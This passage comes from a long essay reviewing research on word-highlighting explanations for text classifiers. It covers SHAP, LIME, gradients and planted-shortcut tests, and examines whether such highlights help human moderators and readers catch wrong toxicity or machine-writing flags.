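Step 4 checks that the classifier learned the shortcut. In every test, the classifiers with a planted shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those without one were right 50% of the time.

The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one marker determined the label. In another, a marker affected the label only if a second special word was also present. In the third, the order of two markers determined the label. Real classifiers learn similar combinations. Earlier studies found that when a film review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models largely ignored the rest of the text.

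The table gives results for Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each figure is the share of planted words that the method placed at the top of its ranking. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT: one marker | BERT: marker in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one marker | LSTM: marker in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
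| Size of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% | 37% | 54% | 56% |
| Gradient × input | 41% | 43% | 47% | 100% | 68% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 41% | 43% | 47% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100% | 59% | 78% | 100% | 85% | 66% |

The plain gradient was almost perfect for BERT, although many researchers had considered it too simple. It was poor for the LSTM, where integrated gradients worked well despite doing poorly on BERT. LIME always found single-word markers but often missed part of a combination, so an engineer who had tested it only on single words would have trusted it too much.

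Small technical choices also had large effects. A tool has to reduce each word's list of gradients to one score. Scoring words by the overall size of their gradients found 99% of single markers in BERT, but scoring them by the average found about 41%, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the average, identified planted words in 12% to 13% of cases. Integrated gradients found 41% of single markers with a baseline of zeros and 69% with BERT's own placeholder for a missing word.

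A good result shows that a method can find this kind of shortcut in this kind of classifier, but the method might still miss a real bias against a group. The planted markers always determine the label, whereas "Muslim" appears in both harmless and hateful posts, so a classifier may learn to rely on it only partly. The size of the gradient also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word raised or lowered the score.

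### Different methods, different words

Without such a test, an engineer may have several highlights and no way to choose between them. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which four methods scored the word "eastwood" for the same BERT classifier. One method gave it the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest and the fourth gave it a middling score. Somebody who suspected that the classifier reacted to actors' names could find support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

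Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists.

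This standard is so strict that two lists of the same 11 words would score zero if one list moved the top word to the bottom and every other word up a place. Other measures showed more agreement. The rankings from LIME had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with those from the other methods, and the rankings from SHAP had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4.

Explanation methods that measure different things can give conflicting results without any of them being wrong, but users rarely know which measure they need. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, they showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

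*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier itself so that different explanation methods agree more about it. Users would then see fewer conflicting highlights, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. An engineer would still need a deletion test or a planted shortcut to check whether the classifier used the highlighted words.

People can also manipulate explanations without noticeably changing the classifier's decisions, as Sarpong and Commey note.

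### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot establish

The problem is partly mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attribution scores add up to the difference between the classifier's score for the input and its average score for the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the classifier adds up separate effects of its input features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which are usually seen as advantages.

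The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the classifier behaves near a particular input. For example, does the score change if one feature changes a little, or does it stay the same? The user sees only the attribution score and uses some rule to decide. Let sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of recognizing a classifier that reacts to the change, and specificity its worst-case chance of recognizing one that does not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every such rule,

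specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "it reacts" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the attribution score can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing.

For example, suppose the only feature is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input. Completeness then requires its attribution to equal the score for 1 minus the score for 0.

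| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Behaviour close to 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Flat | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rises steeply | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | Flat | 0.8 |

A and B have the same attribution, but only B reacts to a small change. C has a high attribution but doesn't react. In the general proof, we likewise keep the classifier's behavior fixed near the input and change it farther away until the attribution takes any value we choose.

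This requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the small neighbourhood in question. Second, the family of possible classifiers must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but a word-weight model's sum *z* does not, because each word has the same effect everywhere.

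The theorem applies less directly to text than to other data. Integrated gradients treats a word as a list of numbers that can vary continuously, which fits the theorem's first assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof also extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word that is only present or absent has just two, so SHAP scores calculated by blanking out words may fall outside the theorem. These scores can still mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a single change. In the post with two insults, "pathetic" has a high Shapley value, but removing it hardly lowers the classifier's score.

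The theorem also covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but not on text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients were sometimes much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

Some questions do have reliable answers. For extremely small changes, the gradient is enough. For larger changes, the user can run the classifier many times. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, which assumes a limit on how fast the score can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a classifier reacts to a 5% change in any of ten features, with no false alarms. Necessity and sufficiency scores for words use the same basic approach.

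### Validating a method for one classifier and one question

Defenders of attribution methods can accept all these results and reply that nobody needs a method that works for every classifier and every question. An engineer can test a method on the classifier they use and the fault they suspect. For example, Bastings and colleagues recommend the size of the gradient over more complex methods for someone who uses BERT and wants to know whether a simple combination of words can decide the label.

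A platform that suspected its BERT classifier of reacting to group names could follow the same procedure. It would plant an invented name in copies of its training posts, train a test version of the classifier on them, and keep only the highlighting methods that ranked the name highest. The test would be more realistic if the name predicted the label most of the time but not always.

Validation with planted faults is a good answer to the theorem because it adds knowledge about one classifier, which the theorem leaves out. It also explains how integrated gradients can be useful on one model and nearly useless on another. But validation covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant, and the platform may have to repeat it after changing the model. Bastings and colleagues warn that results could differ for models of another size or depth. A company that can use a language model only through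 an interface may be unable to retrain it. Changing the suspect word and running the model again is then the more practical test.

### Readers can misjudge an accurate highlight

People may misread highlights even when the method that produced them has been validated. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read highlights, separately from the accuracy of any method. They coloured the words of 150 short review sentences at random, with stronger colour meaning greater importance, and told 50 online workers that the colours showed what mattered to a model. For each sentence, the workers rated the importance of one word from 1 to 7. Because the colours defined each word's importance, any other influence on the 7,500 ratings meant that workers had misread the colours.

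Several irrelevant factors affected people's ratings. They rated short words as less important than the colours indicated, perhaps because short words have a smaller coloured area. They gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, which suggests that they partly rated how important the words would have been to them. Capital letters, sentence length and the number of sentences they had already seen also had an effect.

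*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the experiment with longer Wikipedia texts. It confirmed the effects of word length, capital letters and sentence order for both random colours and real SHAP scores.

These biases could hide the faults that matter most in moderation. If a tool gives "gay" and "degenerate" the same colour, a reader may well conclude that the classifier reacted mainly to "degenerate", because it is longer and more insulting. The workers judged sentences from reviews, though, and professional moderators who see highlights every day might learn to read them better.

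Schuff and colleagues also tried showing the scores as bars instead of background colours, which removed the effect of word length. However, a bar chart takes up more space and is slower to compare with the sentence. The researchers also had some success adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected misreading.

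## Whether a highlight can show that a flag is wrong

Suppose that a highlight is faithful and the reviewer reads it as intended. The reviewer now knows which words drove the flag, but still has to decide whether the post breaks the rule. The argument for showing highlights to reviewers runs as follows:

1. The highlight shows what drove the flag.
2. A reviewer can recognise a bad reason for a flag.
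3. A flag made for a bad reason is probably wrong.
4. So highlights help reviewers catch wrong flags.

This argument works well for the *Times* sentence about ethnic hatred. The reviewer sees that "black" is highlighted, realises that the classifier reacted to the name of a group, and clears the post. But even if we accept the first premise, the argument works poorly for other posts.

### Good and bad reasons, right and wrong flags

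The earlier rule bans slurs, insults and threats but lets users quote them to report or condemn abuse. A highlighted word is a good reason for a flag if the rule bans that kind of word, and a bad reason otherwise. The highlighted words are in bold.

| | The flag is right | The flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reason** | "Nobody asked you, you **pathetic moron**" | "A man on the bus called me a **stupid cow**" |
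| **Bad reason** | "The **Muslim** guy next door is a moron" | "… the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is **black** against **black**" |

The flag on the post about the neighbour is correct, but the classifier raised it for a bad reason. A reviewer who overturns the flag because of the highlight puts an insult back online. The classifier's fault harms other posts, such as the one calling the neighbour a dentist. Correct flags raised for bad reasons may be common. The high sufficiency scores that Balkır and colleagues found for "Muslims" came from hateful sentences that the classifiers had flagged correctly.

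The flag on the post about the bus is wrong, but the reason for it looks good. "Stupid cow" is a real insult, and highlighting it draws the reviewer's attention away from "called me". Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call this kind of case "plausible but wrong". They call a correct flag with a bad reason "right for the wrong reason", and add that a person who still decides correctly in such a case gains little, because they have to judge it from scratch.

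A highlight can only point to words in the post. This is a small problem for the post about the bus, because a reviewer who reads the whole sentence will find the quotation. It is a bigger problem for "Touch my chips again, idiot, and I'll kill you", because nothing in the post shows that the writer and the target are friends. A highlight on "idiot" and "kill you" would be accurate, but the reviewer still wouldn't know about the friendship. The flag is wrong only by the friends' own standard. Reclaimed slurs fall in between. "My fellow queers" suggests that the writer belongs to the group, but someone outside the group could also write it.

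Carton and colleagues suggest that people judging toxicity have little trouble finding the words that might offend but struggle to predict how others will take them. If so, the previous three messages would often help a reviewer more than a highlight would.

The words that should have prevented a wrong flag are likely to have low attribution scores, so a faithful display will show them faintly or not at all, even if it marks words that count against the flag, perhaps in a second colour. When a quotation is wrongly flagged, for example, the classifier has not given enough weight to words such as "called me"; if it had, it would not have flagged the post.

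### How much a bad-looking highlight proves

The third premise is that a flag made for a bad reason is probably wrong. This depends on how often correct flags are also made for bad reasons. In a hypothetical queue of 100 flags, 30 are wrong. A bad-looking highlight appears on 60% of the wrong flags and 20% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong flags | Right flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight looks bad | 18 | 14 | 32 |
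| Highlight looks good | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If the reviewer overturns every flag with a bad-looking highlight, 18 harmless posts and 14 harmful ones are restored. Just over half of these flags (18 of 32, or 56%) are wrong. The other 12 wrong flags stay in place because their highlights look reasonable.

The highlight is informative all the same. A bad-looking one is three times as common on wrong flags as on right flags, so it triples the odds that the flag is wrong:

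odds after seeing the highlight = (30 / 70) × (0.60 / 0.20) = 18 / 14

The result depends heavily on how good the classifier is. If only 10 of the 100 flags were wrong, the same policy would restore 6 harmless posts and release 18 harmful ones. With 69 wrong flags, as in the earlier example where precision was 31%, it would restore about 41 harmless posts and release about 6 harmful ones. A flag with a bad-looking highlight is more likely to be wrong than right only if more than a quarter of all flags are wrong. As a platform improves its classifier, overturning flags on this evidence therefore becomes a worse policy, even if the highlights stay just as accurate.

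Whether to overturn the flags also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the original queue, overturning all 32 flags does more good than harm only if a wrong flag is at least 0.78 times as harmful as a miss (14 / 18). A platform might count a missed threat as nine times as harmful as a wrong flag, and overturning all the flags would then be a clear mistake.

Reviewers can more sensibly use the highlight to decide which posts to read carefully. At 18 seconds each, 32 posts take about 10 minutes and all 100 take 30. A reviewer who read only the 32 and judged each one correctly would restore the 18 harmless posts among them without releasing anything harmful. This would save 20 minutes but leave 12 wrong flags uncorrected, because nobody would read those posts.

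This example also shows a difficulty with the term "appropriate reliance", which usually means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and object that people can't tell whether they have achieved it until they know the right answer. Even two identical cases can turn out differently. They prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which means following the AI when a person should expect it to do better than they would. The reviewer who overturned all 32 flags relied on the classifier badly 14 times by the outcome standard, but by the strategy standard those 14 decisions were no worse than the other 18, because the reviewer had the same evidence for all of them.

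### Whether people recognise a bad reason

The second premise seems safe for a word like "black", because everybody knows that the rule lets people mention a group, but it is much less safe for words whose connection with the label is real but not obvious. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied such words by training simple models that give each word a weight to tell one-star Amazon reviews from five-star ones. They found that "problems" counted towards a positive review, as in "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative one, because customers seldom mention fit unless a part doesn't fit.

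The researchers showed 300 online workers four puzzling words each. The workers judged whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the second question was always yes, because removing any of these words made the classifier significantly less accurate. Workers who saw only the word answered the first question correctly 50% of the time and both questions correctly 25% of the time, as expected from random guessing.

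These figures show that a good reason for a flag can look like a bad one. A moderator who doesn't know that neo-Nazis use 88 as a code for "Heil Hitler" could dismiss a highlighted "88" and wrongly clear the post. The figures don't show how often people misjudge highlighted words in general, because Qu and colleagues chose words that a language model predicted people would find puzzling.

Other workers got one or more of three tools: a pie chart showing how many of the training reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative, a list of 50 such reviews, and a list of typical phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes". Workers who saw only the pie chart gave more correct answers but were not significantly better at explaining how customers used the word. Workers did best when they had the chart together with the reviews or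 the phrases.

I would be wary of copying the pie chart into a moderation tool.

A word can predict the label well without being a reason to remove a post. If 70% of the training posts containing "Muslim" were hateful, a chart of that figure might persuade a reviewer to accept the word as evidence of hate, which is the fault the highlight should have exposed. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone can lead people to accept a word as strong evidence without understanding why.

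### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld think that explanations of a classifier's reasoning are mostly the wrong kind of help for a person making a single decision. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze can be solved and draws the path. Finding the path might take a person a long time, but checking it takes seconds, and how the AI found it doesn't matter.

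Fok and Weld use a demanding standard of success, complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They list 29 results from published experiments. In five, they judge that the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five achieved complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people in those experiments also achieved it when they saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and they did so after the results were published.

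Fok and Weld put toxicity highlights among the explanations that don't allow verification. That seems too strict for some rules. If a platform bans every use of a listed slur, the reader can check the flag by comparing the highlighted word with the list. If the rule excuses quotation, the highlight shows only whether the slur is there, and the reader must still check whether it is quoted. Fok and Weld allow for such intermediate cases, since they treat verifiability as a matter of degree.

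Highlights are better suited to confirming right flags than to exposing wrong ones. A highlighted threat can show that a post breaks the rule, just as a valid path proves that there is a way through the maze. But a highlight on "Muslim" can't show that the rest of the post is harmless, as a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through.

Highlights could still be useful if all they did was make checking easier. Fok and Weld largely agree, and expect that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would still help. In a long post with one threat near the end, a highlight saves the reviewer from searching for it. But the reviewer has to read the whole post to clear it, so a highlight then saves little time.

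Another reply is that an explanation can expose a mistake so obvious that nobody would trust the answer. Fok and Weld's example is an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. They accept that such explanations have sometimes improved decisions, but think clear cases are rare.

Under their thesis, faithfulness also matters less for a single decision. In the post about the neighbour, a reviewer would reach the right verdict from an unfaithful highlight on "moron" but might reach the wrong one from the faithful highlight on "Muslim".

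### Judging whether a machine wrote a text

Platforms, schools and publishers also use classifiers that flag text as machine-written. These flags are much harder to check than toxicity flags. A highlighted insult is itself the violation unless the context excuses it, but a human could have written any phrase highlighted as machine-written, so the phrase is only indirect evidence.

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) reported the most encouraging early result. The tool runs a language model over a text and colours each word by how high it ranked among the model's predictions for that position. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. Text generators of the time mostly produced likely words, so their output was largely green and yellow. Human writers used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often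 as the generators did.

In a test with 35 students, accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them. All the students did the round without colours first and had a short tutorial before the second round, so practice may explain part of the gain. The generated texts came from GPT-2 and from a *Washington Post* system that wrote up local sports results, both far weaker than current models.

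Predictable wording is also a poor sign of machine writing when a human text is famous. Creo and Ranganath (2026) recall in *Show, Don't TELL* that detectors flagged the US Constitution as machine-written in 2023. Colours like GLTR's would presumably have shown a lot of green, because the text appears many times in language models' training data. The reader would have seen an accurate explanation of the flag, even though the flag was wrong.

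More recent detectors use cues that mean even less to a reader. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to explain the errors of a detector that had wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts. The detector's most important cue was the number of paragraphs, which had a median of 17 in the human texts it passed and 1 in those it wrongly flagged.

Having one paragraph is a bad reason to accuse somebody of using AI. But the median number of paragraphs was 1 both for the wrongly flagged human texts and for the 6,141 machine-written texts that the detector flagged correctly. Clearing every flagged text with a single paragraph would clear at least half of the wrongly accused writers, but also more than 3,000 machine-written texts. The third premise of the argument fails on this data, because the bad reason is just as typical of correct flags. The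 finding is still useful to an engineer, because it shows that the detector learned about formatting.

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested whether explanations at least help people understand a detector. The 36 participants, all students with a background in computer science, predicted a detector's decisions on a set of texts, studied explanations of its decisions on other texts, and then predicted its decisions on the first set again.

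| Explanation method | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74% | 64% |
| Anchors | 69% | 70% |
| SHAP | 76% | 78% |

Only the fall for LIME was statistically significant, yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three methods. LIME did no better than random scores on one of the study's tests of faithfulness, so inaccurate highlights may explain part of the fall. Each participant saw only one method, so the groups were small. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing such explanations of these detectors to untrained users.

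Newer tools explain their flags in words. *TELL*, Creo and Ranganath's detector, marks passages and gives a written reason why each looks human or machine-written. In one text about computer networks, it marked a claim that a system uses two servers, one of which is both the server and the client. A reader can confirm the contradiction, but people also contradict themselves. Five language models rated TELL's comments above those of human experts in 72% of comparisons, but no people judged the comments. Creo and Ranganath also looked at some of TELL's mistakes and in many cases found no clear sign of who wrote the text. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a detector that displays evidence for both human and machine authorship. Two automatic judges rated at least 94.5% of its written explanations as faithful to that evidence, but this doesn't show that a reader could use them to catch a mistake.

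Experienced readers may be able to interpret a highlighted phrase that means nothing to a novice. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports that frequent users detect machine-written text accurately.

The best evidence that explanations can help ordinary readers with this task comes from Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They first collected 21,263 decisions from volunteers, who read short texts alongside hints from current language models about what to look for. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time and mistook 39% of the human-written texts for machine-written ones. The hints tended to list signs of human authorship whether a person or a machine had written the text.

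Shu and colleagues then used these decisions to train a program that predicts how a person will respond to a given text and hint. They trained a language model to write hints that lead people to the right answer, using the program's predictions as the reward. In a new experiment, readers with these hints were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more often than with the alternatives. The method also worked for guessing a politician's party from a speech.

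This partly answers Fok and Weld, because the hints improved decisions that readers had no sure way to verify. But it doesn't meet their standard of complementary performance if the language models do better alone, and Shu and colleagues describe the models as strong detectors. Even with the hints, more than a third of the readers' decisions were wrong.

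## What reviewers do when suspect words are highlighted

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines over-reliance as failing to correct a wrong prediction, and under-reliance as failing to accept a right one. In a moderation queue, a reviewer who upholds a wrong flag may be over-relying on the model, and one who clears a right flag may be under-relying on it.

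It is hard to be sure in any single case, because people also make mistakes of their own. A reviewer who upholds the flag on "A man on the bus called me a stupid cow" might have removed the post without any help from the classifier. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme that deals with this by recording a person's judgement before and after they see the advice:

| First judgement | Classifier | Final judgement | Outcome |
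|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

If someone agreed with the classifier from the start, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on it. Most experiments with highlights record only one judgement per post, so they compare people who saw highlights with people who did not.

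### An experiment with an unreliable classifier

Carton and colleagues designed their 2020 experiment to find out whether highlights help people overrule a classifier that is often wrong:

1. They chose 96 Wikipedia comments, in two sets of 48. Each set had 12 comments from each of four levels of toxicity, and the classifier had predicted the right level for half of them.
2. They asked 108 online workers for their personal opinions, so that 54 people rated each comment. The share who called a comment toxic determined the right answer: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75%.
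3. They asked 480 other workers to guess the right level for 48 comments each. There were six conditions with 80 workers in each, and every correct guess earned five cents.

Judged against the new ratings, the classifier was wrong on 62% of the comments. The researchers wanted many errors because the model in earlier experiments had been more accurate than the people, so an explanation could raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the model. Here, persuasion alone would not have helped, and the instructions warned workers that the model was not entirely reliable.

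The highlights were red and came in the full, partial and keyword versions described earlier. "Too high" in the table means that workers guessed a higher toxicity level than the correct one.

| What workers saw with the comment | Right level | Too high | Too low | Same level as the classifier | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 17.9% | 27.6% | 43.2% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 13.3% | 35.3% | 43.6% | 9.75 |
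| Prediction | 52.5% | 16.0% | 31.5% | 53.5% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 13.9% | 33.7% | 53.3% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 11.6% | 35.7% | 51.9% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 13.5% | 34.6% | 53.1% | 9.88 |

Highlights did not make workers more accurate. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. But all five groups that had help did slightly worse than the group that had none.

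Seeing the prediction made workers agree with the classifier more often. They did better on comments where it was right and worse on comments where it was wrong. Highlights did not help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. When people saw no prediction, highlights reduced what the paper calls the false positive rate from 0.179 to 0.133 and raised the false negative rate from 0.276 to 0.353. Both changes were statistically significant. When people saw a prediction, the rates moved in the same directions (0.160 to 0.139 and 0.315 to 0.337), but the changes were not significant.

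### What the fall in false positives costs

In every condition, these two rates and the share of right answers add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they must all be shares of all judgements. This is not how such rates are usually defined, and the 0.133 does not mean that workers judged 13% of the harmless comments toxic. Some of the errors would not matter to a platform with a single threshold. For example, a worker who guessed "50% to 75%" when the right answer was "over 75%" guessed too low, but both answers mean that most people found the comment toxic.

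Since both figures are shares of the same total, they can be compared directly. In 1,000 judgements, highlights prevented 46 that were too harsh and added 77 that were too lenient. With c_FP and c_FN again as the costs of a false positive and a false negative, the exchange is worthwhile only when

46 × c_FP > 77 × c_FN, or c_FP / c_FN > 1.7

A platform might accept this for crude jokes if it considers wrongly removing one twice as bad as leaving one up. For threats, it might consider a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, in which case highlights would prevent 46 units of harm and cause 693.

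The figure of 1.7 applies to a set of comments, about half of which were toxic. If most posts in a queue were harmless, reviewers would have fewer violations to miss, and highlights might be worthwhile at a lower ratio.

A queue of flagged posts also differs from the experiment because the classifier has labelled every post in it a violation. Carton and colleagues found that highlights tended to lower agreement with predictions that a comment was toxic and raise agreement with predictions that it was not. Only the first tendency would affect a queue of flags, and it suggests that reviewers who see highlights would clear more posts, including some that break the rule.

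### What people overlook

Carton and colleagues think that people concentrate on the highlighted text and neglect the rest, which may also contain evidence of toxicity. When the classifier misses an insult, the insult isn't highlighted, and the reader may overlook it. People were somewhat willing to question the evidence that was highlighted, but less willing to question the absence of highlights.

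This explanation fits the results, but the experiment measured people's answers and speed, not what they read. Alternatively, a highlight may make a comment seem milder. Someone who sees only "morons" marked may decide that one such word would not offend most people.

*HateBuffer* (2025) offers more evidence that people judge posts by single words. People moderating hate speech often decided by checking whether a comment contained explicit expressions, although at least one participant gave more weight to the overall content. Highlights could strengthen this habit. Reviewers who rely on it may wrongly flag a post that quotes an insult without breaking any rule, and may miss a sexist comment such as "Women belong in the kitchen" because it contains no explicit words.

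The keyword highlights did about as well as the full ones, although they came from a separate model. Faithful highlights therefore gave workers no measurable advantage over a simple list of rude words. However, the classifier rated about half of the comments harmless, and all three versions marked little or nothing in those. Comments chosen to bring out the differences between the versions might have given another result.

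The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. Showing a prediction added 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because workers had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights removed the delay. Saving 1.9 seconds on each of the 28,800 flags in the earlier example would save about 15 hours in total. Carton and colleagues nonetheless suggest that a platform with time to spare may do better without highlights, because reviewers then have to work through any disagreement with the classifier themselves.

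The workers were not trained moderators. They saw comments without the surrounding conversation, and they predicted other people's opinions instead of applying a written rule. The classifier was much less accurate than in normal use, where it chose the right level for 86% of comments, so workers may have trusted it less than a reviewer would. The highlights had no shading and did not mark words that counted against toxicity. The result may not apply to other tasks either. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) contrasts it with a study in which the same type of explanation made people more accurate at predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

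### Easier work and more trust

In other studies, highlights also made the work feel easier, but there was little evidence that they improved decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of experiments in which online workers sorted texts. Highlights reduced the effort but did not raise accuracy, and poor highlights could lower it.

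*Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Meske and Bunde, 2022) surveyed 360 people who had moderated social media. Half used an interface that highlighted the words behind each hate-speech prediction, and half used one without highlights. Those with highlights reported much less mental effort. They also found the system more informative and trustworthy, and felt they understood it better. The study did not measure whether highlights improved their decisions, so they may also have trusted some wrong flags more.

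Before that survey, the researchers interviewed 11 moderators about an early version. One found the highlight colours too intrusive for long periods of work, and another saw no use for a bar chart of the most important words. The researchers toned down the colours and removed the chart.

Agreement with a classifier is another poor substitute for accuracy. In *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues divided 40 volunteers, mostly students, into four groups. One group used a dashboard with SHAP highlights, a confidence display and similar posts. The other three saw only a suggested label, which came from a person, the classifier, or a person who had revised the classifier's label. Agreement was highest with the dashboard for German posts, at 76%, and with the revised labels for English posts.

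Geleta and colleagues took the German result as a sign of better decisions, but their German classifier was right only 68% of the time on test data. If it did equally well on the posts in the study, people who agreed with 76% of its labels must have accepted wrong labels on at least 8% of the posts. The groups were also too small for the differences between them to mean much.

Highlights may make moderators' work less distressing. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave 283 online workers 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people. Half of the flags were wrong. One group saw only the tweets, a second saw LIME highlights, and a third saw a version of each tweet slightly rewritten so that the classifier would not flag it.

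Before and after the task, the workers rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, on a five-point scale. Their total rose by an average of 3.4 points without an explanation and 1.7 points with highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at the few most hateful words without taking in the whole sentence. That would explain the smaller increase, but a reviewer who does this could also miss the context that makes a flag wrong.

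The study found no significant difference in accuracy between people shown highlights and people shown no explanation. It does report that people shown highlights were significantly more accurate than people shown rewritten tweets, but the averages were 47.6% and 46.5%. A gap that small would not be significant with fewer than 100 people in each group and the spread of scores the paper gives, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

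The rewritten tweets also had disadvantages. Asian workers who saw them reported a larger rise in discomfort than other workers (4.1 points against 1.7). Workers who saw the rewritten tweets also shifted more towards agreeing with biased statements about China and South Korea than those who saw no explanation. This is possibly because some rewritten tweets were still insulting, although the classifier labelled them harmless.

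Reviewers who see highlights every day might also learn how the classifier goes wrong. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2022) tested similar learning with classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews. People first studied reviews with highlights, then edited new reviews without them, trying to make the classifier less confident. When the classifier was BERT, highlights from ordinary methods did not help. People did much better after seeing general word weights from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. A moderation team may therefore learn more from a general warning that its classifier gives too much weight to "Muslim" than from highlights on hundreds of separate posts.

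### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials with large language models also show little benefit. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4 gave a verdict on each reply and, in some conditions, highlighted the parts that met the standard for good praise. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%.

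Highlights did not significantly change accuracy. Tutors were right 70.3% of the time with the AI's verdict alone and 70.7% with highlights added. Online workers were right 74.2% of the time without highlights and 76.2% with them. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict. The next table covers only the replies that the AI misjudged.

| What people saw | Tutors who were wrong | Online workers who were wrong |
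|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 52% | 54% |
| AI verdict | 66% | 76% |
| AI verdict and highlights | 65% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues call all these errors over-reliance, but people without advice also got more than half of these replies wrong. The AI's verdict probably caused only the additional errors, about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online workers. Highlights made no significant difference to either group. The AI was always right on the first five replies in each condition, which may have encouraged people to trust it.

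Highlights also slowed tutors down, unlike in Carton and colleagues' experiment. Tutors took 5.9 seconds per reply with the verdict alone and 11.1 seconds with highlights. Highlights could not save much reading time because tutors needed only about six seconds to judge a reply without them.

This fits an argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people are more likely to check an explanation when checking takes much less effort than doing the task. If so, highlights should be more useful in a long post than in a single sentence.

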